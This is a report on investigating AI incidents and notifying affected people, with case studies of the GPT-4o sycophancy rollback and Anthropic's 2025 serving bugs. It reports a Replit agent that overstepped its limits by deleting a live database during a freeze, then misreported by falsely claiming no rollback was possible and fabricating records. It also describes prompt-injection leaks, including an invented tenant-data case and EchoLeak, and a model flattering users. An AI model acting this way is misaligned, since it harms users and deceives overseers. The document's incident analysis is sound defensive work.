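# Reviewing AI failures after the fact and telling the people affected

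## What a post-incident review is and how causes are sorted

A post-incident review, which engineers also call a postmortem, is a written inquiry into what happened in a failure, why it happened and what will change. Hospitals, airlines and companies that run large websites conduct them. AI developers have begun to do the same when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, an automated agent deletes records it was told to leave alone, or someone uses a model to commit a crime.

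After an AI failure, the developer has to find out why it happened and tell the affected parties, meaning the users, bystanders and organisations that the incident harmed or exposed, whether or not they were customers. A notice is a message sent directly to an affected party. A blog post or a report to an authority does not count as a notice, since it may never reach that party. The developer cannot describe the incident accurately without knowing what happened, and it may not look very hard for the cause if it dreads having to describe it.

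Neither reviewing AI failures nor telling the people affected has settled rules yet. AI Investigations, a public resource for practitioners last revised in June 2026, found no established method for investigating AI incidents and no shared standard of evidence. None of the three incidents in its case files had led to a published formal investigation. Three cases picked by one practitioner are weak evidence about the industry, and some developers have published long reviews of their own failures. But most of the practice comes from older industries.

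### Where the blameless review comes from

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early through cloud on its way into Dulles Airport, outside Washington, and struck a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board (NASA, 2021). The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place without crashing. They reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines. NASA's *ASRS*, an account of the reporting system that followed the crash, traces the idea of a national system to this inability to share warnings between airlines.

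The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 but soon recognised that pilots would not readily confess to the body that could suspend their certificates. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish anyone in aviation, to collect the reports and remove the names. NASA has done so since April 1976. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), people who report a violation within ten days avoid a fine and suspension only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and if they have had no other finding against them in the previous five years. The FAA may still make a finding of violation.

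NASA reasoned that the best way to learn why people acted as they did is to ask them, and that they will generally answer if the answer cannot be used against them. It also saw that a company's private scheme falls short because fear of liability distorts the inquiry and managers have a motive to hide whatever makes the company look bad. METR, a research group that tests AI models, has proposed independent investigations of AI incidents, which would address the same weakness.

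Fear of blame can stop people from reporting errors they witness. *From blame to learning* reports that hospital nurses are often the first to see a medical error, but some say nothing, even when a patient is at risk, because they fear punishment or a ruined reputation. PSNet's *Culture of Safety* (2019), a primer from the US government's agency for healthcare research, still describes individual blame as a pervasive problem in medicine.

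John Allspaw applied the argument to software in a 2012 essay for the engineering blog of Etsy, the online marketplace where he worked. He later reposted it on his own site, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. He calls a review blameless when the engineers whose actions contributed to an accident can describe what they did and when, what they saw, what they expected and what they assumed, without fear of punishment. He argues that punishing an engineer for an error makes the next error more likely. Engineers stop trusting managers and withhold details, so managers lose track of how people really do the work, and hidden weaknesses stay hidden. To break this cycle, reviewers ask why the action made sense to the person at the time, because the person would not have taken it if it hadn't.

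In his essay, Allspaw used the distinction between first and second stories from the book *Behind Human Error*. A first story ends when somebody has found the human error, while a second story starts there and treats the error as an effect of deeper weaknesses in the organisation. When Etsy (2016) published a guide to running review meetings, Allspaw called his earlier essay "necessarily, void of pragmatic guidance".

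Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in its book on site reliability engineering (the craft of keeping large online services running), describes blameless review as a routine. Teams decide in advance which events call for a review, such as any loss of data or a failure of monitoring, to avoid arguing about it afterwards. The people writing the review assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. Google credits the practice with fewer outages but gives no figures, and PSNet describes the record of hospital programmes as mixed. The case for blamelessness rests mainly on the mechanism, which is hard to dispute, and on the experience of people who run such reviews.

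### Whether blameless means unaccountable

In a "blameless" review, engineers remain "very much on the hook" for making the company safer, as Allspaw put it. They know more than anyone about their own error, so they should help design the repair. But someone whose private messages leaked may hear "blameless" as a polite way of saying that nobody is responsible.

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who moved from aviation safety to hospitals, wrote an influential paper in 2001 on "just culture", which tries to reconcile safe reporting with accountability. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he separates inadvertent human error from at-risk behaviour, such as skipping an identity check because one knows the patient, and from recklessness, which deserves punishment. *Adverse event reporting and patient safety* recommends redesigning the system after an error, coaching people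 who take shortcuts, and considering discipline for the reckless. The response depends on the person's choice, regardless of the damage that followed, so a surgeon who refuses the safety pause before an operation deserves a sanction even if the patient is fine. Some critics want to go further, and *No Blame No Gain?* argues for replacing medicine's no-blame culture with a culture of responsibility.

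Marx added that the organisation is accountable for the harm itself, and this applies directly to AI companies. A blameless review protects the engineer who shipped the update from blame by her employer, but the employer must still answer to the people the update hurt.

Inside the company, accountability lies mostly in what happens after the meeting. A companion workbook has a second chapter of the same name, Google's *Postmortem Culture*, about a real outage in which a fault in maintenance software erased the disks of a whole class of servers, worldwide, within minutes. The chapter sets a bad review of the outage beside a good one:

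- The bad review came out four months later, named culprits, listed four owners for the document and hardly any for the actions, and proposed to make people less prone to error.
- The good review came out within a week. Every action had an owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that somebody could verify, such as an alert that fires when more than a set share of machines drops out.

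Actions also need a deadline, since Google lists actions that take too long to close among the likely reasons for a repeated incident. A similar fault occurred three years after the outage, and Google reports that the earlier repairs had greatly reduced the damage. Finishing the work is evidently hard enough that a follow-up article, *Postmortem Action Items*, deals only with that.

tianpan.co's *The AI Incident Postmortem Nobody Writes* (2026), a post on an engineer's blog, tells of the opposite outcome. A recommendation engine had shown people offensive content. At the review the machine-learning engineers pointed at the document store, the data engineers at the prompt, the product engineers at the monitoring, and the infrastructure team at a model version that nobody remembered upgrading. The meeting produced three actions and no owners, and the same failure shipped again six weeks later.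 The anecdote names no company, so it illustrates more than it proves. Still, it is easy to believe that teams who have learned not to blame a colleague will blame a colleague's component instead.

### What reviewers of an AI failure examine

Engineers usually notice an ordinary outage quickly, because pages stop loading. An AI system can do harm while every server runs perfectly. It can also do a lot of harm fast: Microsoft, in a post on incident response, warns that a gap in a safety classifier (a separate program that scores inputs or outputs for danger) can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees one. Reviewers therefore need what an outage report contains, and also:

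- the exact model version, since a provider may change the model behind an unchanged product name
- changes in training since the last version that behaved well, including new data and new kinds of user feedback
- the instructions in force, above all the system prompt, which is standing text from the developer that comes before every conversation
- the classifier's score for the harmful exchange, and the thresholds for blocking it or sending it to a person
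- the tools that the model could use, and the permissions it held
- transcripts, with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before or while it acts
- the tests that this version passed before release, and whether any of them could have caught the fault
- warnings from users, staff or automatic monitors, and what became of them
- the times at which the harm began, the first warning arrived, somebody read it, and the company acted

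NASA's advice to ask the participants is harder to follow when one of them is a model. The model will produce an explanation on request, but AI Investigations advises treating such statements as artifacts, not testimony. One of its case files concerns a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on all changes, then wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible and fabricated records. Investigators should therefore find out early whether an agent could write to its own logs. Stopping an agent can also destroy evidence of its state, so the site advises revoking its credentials first, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and killing it only as a last resort.

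Blaming the model explains an incident no better than blaming an engineer does. "The model made it up" is only a first story, because it doesn't explain what in the training, the instructions or the surroundings made that output likely.

Failures are also harder to reproduce than in ordinary software. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful answer once and harmless answers the next nineteen times. AI Investigations calls findings from reruns "rates, not facts". Suppose a model fails on a certain prompt in 1 run out of 100. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is 0.99 to the power *n*, or about 82 per cent for 20 runs and 5 per cent for 300. An engineer who sees no failure in 20 runs has therefore learned very little, and a service that receives such prompts 100,000 times a day would still fail about 1,000 times a day. As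 a rule of thumb, if *n* runs produce no failures, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

Comparing failure rates helps reviewers identify causes. They can run the same inputs a few hundred times on the versions before and after an update, or with and without one line of the instructions, while holding everything else fixed. If the old version or the original state of the tools is gone, they are measuring a somewhat different system from the one that failed.

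### Sorting the causes

Most incidents have several contributing factors, conditions without which the incident would have been less likely or less harmful. A reviewer can sort them as follows:

- Model cause: the model itself behaved wrongly, because of how its developer trained or tuned it.
- Classifier cause: the detection layer missed danger, flagged harmless use, or raised a flag on which nobody acted properly.
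- Threat cause: a person or group deliberately worked to misuse the system or defeat its safeguards.
- System cause: something around the model was at fault, such as the serving software, the instructions, the permissions or the test environment.
- Response failure: a warning was available, but people or procedures did not act on it in time.

The last two entries are needed because a carelessly granted permission and a user's warning that nobody read don't fit under model, classifier or threat.

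Reviewers place a factor by asking which layer would have stopped the harm if it had worked as specified. This helps them avoid some natural mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* is about the developer of the Claude models. If anything dangerous had passed through those chats, reviewers would have had to ask why the filters were off, which is a question about the system. The failure would have looked at first like a classifier cause, but the filters would not have missed anything, because they were not running.

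In an invented case, a housing association uses an AI assistant to answer tenants' email. At six on a Friday evening, an outsider sends it a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant replies with the names and phone numbers of 35 tenants. Three more messages, the first on Saturday morning, bring the total to 140 tenants. At eight on Monday, a staff member opens the review queue and finds a flag from Friday.

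| Layer | Specification | What happened | Would it have stopped the harm, working as specified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Treat text in incoming mail as information, never as orders | The current version obeyed the outsider in 31 of 200 reruns, the previous version in 2 of 200 | Yes |
| Classifier | Block replies that score above 0.80; flag those above 0.60 for staff | The first reply scored 0.62, so it went out with a flag | No; it did work as specified |
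| Permissions | Let the assistant read the whole tenant register | It read the whole register | No; it did work as specified |
| Human review | Read every flag within four hours | Staff read the flag after 62 hours | For 105 of the 140 tenants |

The test correctly identifies both the model and the human review as causes. The model would have leaked nothing if it had kept to its specification, and a reviewer who read promptly could have limited the leak to 35 people. The update seems to explain much of the model's failure, given the jump from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent.

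The table leaves out the attacker because an attacker has no specification to meet. An incident has a threat cause if the harm would not have happened without someone trying to cause it. That is true here, so this incident also has a threat cause. But if the reviewers stopped at "we were attacked", the association would remain as exposed as before.

The permissions show a weakness in the test. The assistant had access to the whole register, as its designers had requested, so nothing malfunctioned. But if it had been able to open only the sender's own file, it could not have given away anyone else's number. When a layer worked as specified but failed to prevent harm, reviewers also have to ask whether the specification was sensible. They should ask the same about the blocking threshold of 0.80. The unread flag counts as both a classifier cause and a response failure because the definitions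 overlap, but this does no harm as long as someone is responsible for the repair.

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which Claude models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, and could not identify a single root cause. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. Anthropic had deliberately run the tests without its usual classifiers and monitoring, so the classifiers had not failed. The models did have their safety training, but it was not enough to prevent the misbehavior.

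This report sorts the causes of AI incidents into model, classifier and threat, a working scheme that helps reviewers avoid forgetting a layer. No published standard appears to use this split, and AI Investigations lists none that does. The closest parallel on its list is a 2025 vocabulary from Microsoft's AI red team, the staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. That vocabulary distinguishes misalignment, misuse and operational failure, which AI Investigations describes as often inseparable in practice. tianpan.co proposes its own four layers. Sorting belongs at the end of an inquiry, because at the start investigators seldom know whether an agent went wrong unprompted, served somebody's purpose or was compromised by an attack.

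### The framework of Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan

A more developed alternative comes from Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They write about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a payment account, and they borrow from aviation the habit of tracing an accident back along a chain of causes. Their chain has these links:

- System factors stay the same wherever the agent runs. They include training data, human feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its inputs, outputs and tools.
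- Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion: an unclear task, a tool that fails or has too much access, information that is missing, false or hostile.
- Cognitive errors come closest to the harm. The agent overlooks an input, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out a good choice wrongly. The authors use the term for observable flaws in behaviour and do not claim that agents think as people do.

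The two schemes classify some causes differently. Excessive permissions are a system cause in the working scheme but a contextual factor for Ezell and colleagues, who also count an attacker's message as contextual and put a faulty classifier under scaffolding. Their framework has no heading for staff who leave a warning unread, which is a gap because a late human response can determine how many people an incident affects. It is better at describing what happened during the agent's run, for which the working scheme has only "the model behaved wrongly". Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between their categories are unclear, and advise putting each factor wherever it best helps to find a remedy.

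Their worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a malicious email could make the assistant disclose confidential data. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. From the public record, the authors could identify a possible cause at every step in the chain of events. They could not tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the hostile instructions or had recognised them and complied anyway, and those two faults may well need different fixes.

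They argue that investigators need three kinds of records to settle such questions. Activity logs should cover every component's inputs and outputs, with timestamps and reasoning traces. System documentation should include the exact version, a change log, and settings such as the random seed. For serious incidents, investigators may also need access to the same model in the same environment. Tool records should show what each tool allowed, what the agent tried to do with it, and its state before, during and after. A reasoning trace is useful evidence, but it does not always match the process that produced the action.

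Much of this material is sensitive, so the paper distinguishes what belongs in an incident report from what a developer should keep and hand over on request. Inquiries can fail if the developer hasn't kept the material. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its rules. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. Microsoft urges companies to decide how to reconcile privacy with investigation before an incident, because the decision is no easier under time pressure. Public incident databases cannot replace the missing records, since they draw on news articles and voluntary reports.

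### What an honest notice answers

Authorities may receive a full analysis of causes, and under the European code of practice they are due one, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the duty. An affected person needs something shorter and sooner. People hit by an outage are waiting for an explanation, Google observes in its workbook, and the longer they wait the more they fill the gap from imagination. That argues for writing before the review is complete, and so for a notice that is frank about what the company has yet to find out. It should answer these questions:

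- What happened, and when did it start and stop?
- Whom did it affect, and how can the recipient tell whether they are among them?
- What harm could follow?
- What does the company not yet know?
- What has it done so far?
- What should the recipient do now?
- How will the company correct the notice if part of it proves wrong?

The housing association could answer all of them by Monday afternoon. Between Friday evening and Sunday, an outsider used the email assistant to obtain the names and phone numbers of about 140 tenants, including the recipient. The likely harm is phone fraud, so tenants should hang up on anyone who claims to be calling from the association and ring back on its published number. The association has cut off the assistant's access to the register. It does not know whether the outsider has passed the numbers on, and it will write again on a stated date.

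The association could not yet promise that nobody else was affected, because nobody had finished reading the logs. An estimate is still worth giving if the notice labels it as one. The association also should not blame the whole event on a criminal attack. Even if that were true, it would mislead tenants about how well the association had looked after their data, since by Monday morning its staff knew about the flag that had sat unread all weekend. If the logs later show that a 141st tenant was affected, the association owes that person a first notice and everyone else a correction.

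## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users (April 2025)

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Developers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). This New York Times investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

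OpenAI described behaviour more serious than harmless praise for a joke. The model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is probably the clearest account any developer has published of a failure caused by the model itself. Nobody attacked the system, and OpenAI did not attribute the failure to a classifier.

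### From rollout to rollback

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI starts to roll out the update.
- Friday 25 April: The rollout is complete. In the release notes, OpenAI mentions "subtle changes" to the way the model responds.
- Sunday 27 April: After two days of watching usage and feedback, staff conclude that the model is misbehaving. Late that night they change the system prompt to limit the damage.
- Monday 28 April: They begin to restore an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours because they want to avoid causing new faults on the way.
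- Tuesday 29 April: OpenAI publishes a short explanation.
- Friday 2 May: OpenAI publishes its full review.

The change to the system prompt was only a stopgap. OpenAI later explained in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model, that prompts are easy to edit but affect a model's answers less than further training does.

OpenAI responded quickly. It finished the rollback five days after users were first exposed to the update and published a detailed review three days later. The flattery was so obvious that users complained right away, which helped. A milder version might have lasted much longer, and there is evidence that one did.

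### How training came to reward flattery

OpenAI starts with a base model that has learned from a large body of text, and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals may reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Engineers decide how much each signal counts, and these weights shape the model's behaviour as much as the signals do.

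The April update combined several changes to user feedback, data freshness and memory (ChatGPT's use of what a person said in earlier conversations), each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer.

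An invented calculation shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to tolerate flattery. Suppose that a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. Three signals score each answer from 0 to 1:

| Signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Personal touch | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Predicted thumbs-up | 0.4 | 0.9 |

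The total reward is a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1, so each new signal reduces the weight of the primary one.

| Weights (primary, personal, thumbs) | Candid total | Flattering total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0, 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| 0.7, 0, 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

In the last row, the candid answer scores 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.63, and the flattering one scores 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.67. Engineers who tested either new signal alone would have seen the candid answer score clearly higher, but with both signals it loses by 0.04. Even a small margin can matter a great deal, because training repeatedly pushes the model towards the higher-scoring answer.

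OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it did not explain whether the memory change acted through a reward signal. The example shows only that changes that pass their tests individually can still fail when combined.

The result resembles reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. In this case, though, the developers had themselves added a signal that rewarded agreeable answers.

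OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Engineers could measure each change's effect by training several versions, each with one change left out, and counting how often each version flatters people. OpenAI published no such comparison with its review. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more definite account, in which teams analyzed the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Both accounts point to user feedback, so the explanation is probably broadly right, but outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

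### Why the tests missed it

Before a launch, OpenAI checked a new model in several ways. In offline evaluations, it tested the model on fixed sets of prompts. In an A/B test, it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length in what they called a "vibe check". Separate safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do.

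The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and some experts told the New York Times they were astounded that OpenAI had none.

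The A/B test could not have made up for this. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings too. If people reward flattery in the moment, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on a test that measures their approval. Such a test is also unlikely to capture harm that appears months later, such as when a user loses her savings on a bad idea.

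Some of the expert testers doing vibe checks reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of these subjective impressions, and it chose to launch the update.

The incident therefore involved a failure in the response to it as well as a problem with the model. The launch tests worked as specified, but the specification was at fault because it left out a behaviour that OpenAI's own rules discouraged.

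### Whether the review was candid as well as blameless

OpenAI's review is blameless in Allspaw's sense of the word, from his work at Etsy. It names nobody and explains why the launch looked reasonable at the time, when the numbers were favourable and the testers' unease was vague. It also calls the decision "the wrong call" and discloses the testers' concerns, which OpenAI could have left out by blaming the missing test. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a developer's blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, Willison (2025) compared the review to a good outage postmortem and identified overruling the vibe checks as the biggest mistake.

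The later reporting makes the review look less complete. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Yet three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. One member of the team said the version had felt off, and the reporters describe it as too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal test results. But a reader of OpenAI's review would think the testers' suspicion was vaguer than these employees describe.

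The review also says little about why the good numbers were so persuasive. According to four employees, people who received this version in the A/B test were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests track but did not explain what part they played in this launch.

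The omission matters because, if the prospect of more frequent use contributed to the decision, advice to value vibe checks more highly will be hard to follow the next time they conflict with usage goals. The pressure to increase use continued into October 2025, when the head of ChatGPT announced a "Code Orange" over competition, linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

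### What OpenAI told its users

OpenAI's short explanation of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had removed an "overly flattering or agreeable" update and acknowledged that sycophantic conversations could cause distress. It said the cause was too much attention to short-term feedback. It left out the testers' doubts, the good A/B results, the lack of a sycophancy test and the poor release notes. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as an ordinary part of training, without mentioning that OpenAI had added a new reward signal based on it for this update.

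OpenAI's April post stated the cause without qualification. After three more days of work, the company called a more detailed explanation an early assessment, a caution the April post needed at least as much. An explanation published around the end of a rollback can be brief and incomplete, but OpenAI could have said that it was still investigating. It could also have mentioned the testers' doubts from before the launch, which it already knew about.

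Readers noticed how little it contained, and Willison had called it "relatively thin". In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, people asked for a log of changes and a way to stay on a stable version. One complained that there was no accountability and that a Twitter post was not enough.

In its May review, OpenAI admitted that it had communicated badly from the start. It had not proactively announced the update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and its release notes contained too little detail about them. The notes for 25 April, which are still in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, described the model as more proactive and "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Users could not have learned from this why the chatbot was flattering them. The Decoder, a news site, reported at the time that there was "as usual" no official changelog,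 and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for praising excessively.

The weak release notes and the missing test are connected, because without measuring flattery OpenAI could not warn users that it had increased. In August 2024, OpenAI had told users of an earlier update that it would like to say exactly how the model's responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such changes was still a research problem.

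OpenAI's reassurance about the rollback was also doubtful. In April it told people that they were using an earlier version "with more balanced behavior". Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was one of them. OpenAI did not restore an older version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. The March version may well have been more balanced than the one it replaced, but OpenAI had only reduced the problem, and users had reason to think it was over.

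Neither post told people what to do if they had acted on the model's advice. OpenAI wrote that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the update had been live for several days. Some of those people may have been deciding whether to leave a job, end a relationship or stop a treatment. A blog post would not have reached most of them. OpenAI could have shown a short message in ChatGPT that gave the dates of the update, explained that the model had been too ready to agree, and advised people to reconsider any important decision it had encouraged.

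Most users had received nothing worse than silly compliments, and the best objection to warning all of them is that it would have caused needless worry. But a message visible only in conversations from those days would have bothered few people. OpenAI could not easily tell whose decisions the flattery had affected, but it could have shown the message without establishing that anyone had come to harm. Harm is difficult to establish. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of them involving suicide, but these cannot simply be attributed to an update that lasted less than a week.

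A coalition of 42 US attorneys general later asked for notices of this kind. Their letter to OpenAI and twelve other companies called for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* quotes the letter's demand that companies "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" they had exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs.

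### What became of the promises

OpenAI's review ended with a list of improvements, but the list didn't include the named owners, deadlines and verifiable end states that Google recommends. The company may have kept those details internal, so outsiders have to look for signs of them in what it published afterwards.

The best evidence concerns OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI reported that the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 on an offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, and that the main GPT-5 model that replaced it scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so a good result on a similar test is partly to be expected. The figures from real traffic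 are more persuasive, though OpenAI produced those too. They also suggest that GPT-4o still flattered people a good deal after the rollback.

Later publications are less informative on this point. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, nor its *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers ChatGPT's new default models in August, lists sycophancy as a heading in its table of contents. Both include results for emotional reliance, a related danger, but a model can flatter a bad business plan without making anyone dependent on it. OpenAI may still run the sycophancy test internally, but the public can no longer follow the score from one default model to the next.

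OpenAI kept its promise of better communication for a while. In June 2025 it announced an upgrade to ChatGPT's voice mode and listed known limitations, including stray sounds that resembled advertisements. It also disclosed that it was withdrawing a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. Its notes on the GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant updates of March and May 2026 describe improvements but no known limitations, although the promise had covered incremental updates. In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally reduced one model's thinking time on 10 January and had since restored it. The correction was honest but came 25 days late. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that it was at least still announcing new models in late October 2026.

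It is harder to tell whether OpenAI carried out its plan for an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some updates early. The model release notes up to August 2026 don't mention one. OpenAI did deliver the choice of personalities it had promised in April, though a user who picks a friendly tone isn't necessarily asking for bad advice.

OpenAI's most important promise was to let bad behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. OpenAI introduced these evaluations while tightening its controls on a model with dangerous cyber capabilities. They show that a model's behaviour can now delay its release, but they don't show that flattery would be enough to do so.

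The August update to ChatGPT's default models, a month earlier, was a harder test of the promise. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable responses fell from 0.967 for the previous default model to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. This was a better reason than it had in April 2025, because the experiments measured bad responses rather than users' approval. Still, OpenAI had again let a reassuring online result outweigh a worrying offline one, and it gave no threshold at which the drop would have stopped the launch.

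## Faults in the software around Claude and Grok

ChatGPT began to flatter people because OpenAI had trained the model further. A chatbot can also get worse while its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, stay the same. Ordinary software between the weights and the user picks a server, adds instructions to the conversation and turns the model's calculations into words. A fault in that software is a system cause, but the user sees only bad answers. Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have both published explanations of such faults. Anthropic explained much more fully than xAI how its faults got past its checks.

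### Three bugs in the servers behind Claude

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. On 17 September it published *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which described three overlapping bugs.

| Bug | Models | Began | Ended |
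|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Fix began 4 September and reached all of Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
| Output corruption | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

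Anthropic had set up servers for a coming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The routing error sent some ordinary, short requests to those servers, and the answers came out worse. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share rose to 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anyone whose request went to a wrong server would probably have their follow-up questions sent there too, so some users could get several bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

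A fault that affects few requests can still reach many people. About 30 per cent of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message go to a wrong server. Even at the initial rate of 0.8 per cent, someone who sent 45 requests would have had about a 30 per cent chance of at least one error if the errors had been independent, though in fact they clustered. Misrouting was much rarer for people who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service. It peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at Amazon and stayed below 0.0004 per cent at Google.

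The output corruption was easier to see. Anthropic had misconfigured some servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A feature meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should rarely appear. A person who asked a question in English might find a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors.

The compiler bug affected how the serving software chooses tokens. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random from the more likely ones. Claude is too large for a single chip, so the software has to compare probabilities held on different chips. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token was sometimes missing from the candidates, and they added a workaround.

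They later traced the problem to rounding. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, ran some steps at higher precision than others. In a simplified example, one step records the best token's probability as 0.4012 while another rounds it to 0.4004. If the software keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.4012, it discards the best token.

In August 2025 the engineers fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared depended on what had run just before, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's account is what Allspaw would call a second story, because it shows readers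 why removing the workaround seemed sensible.

### Why users noticed before the tests did

Before fully deploying a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, tried the system by hand, and released the change to a small group. None of this caught the bugs. According to Anthropic, one reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model may write a wrong line of code, then fix it and pass the test, even though a user would have seen the mistake.

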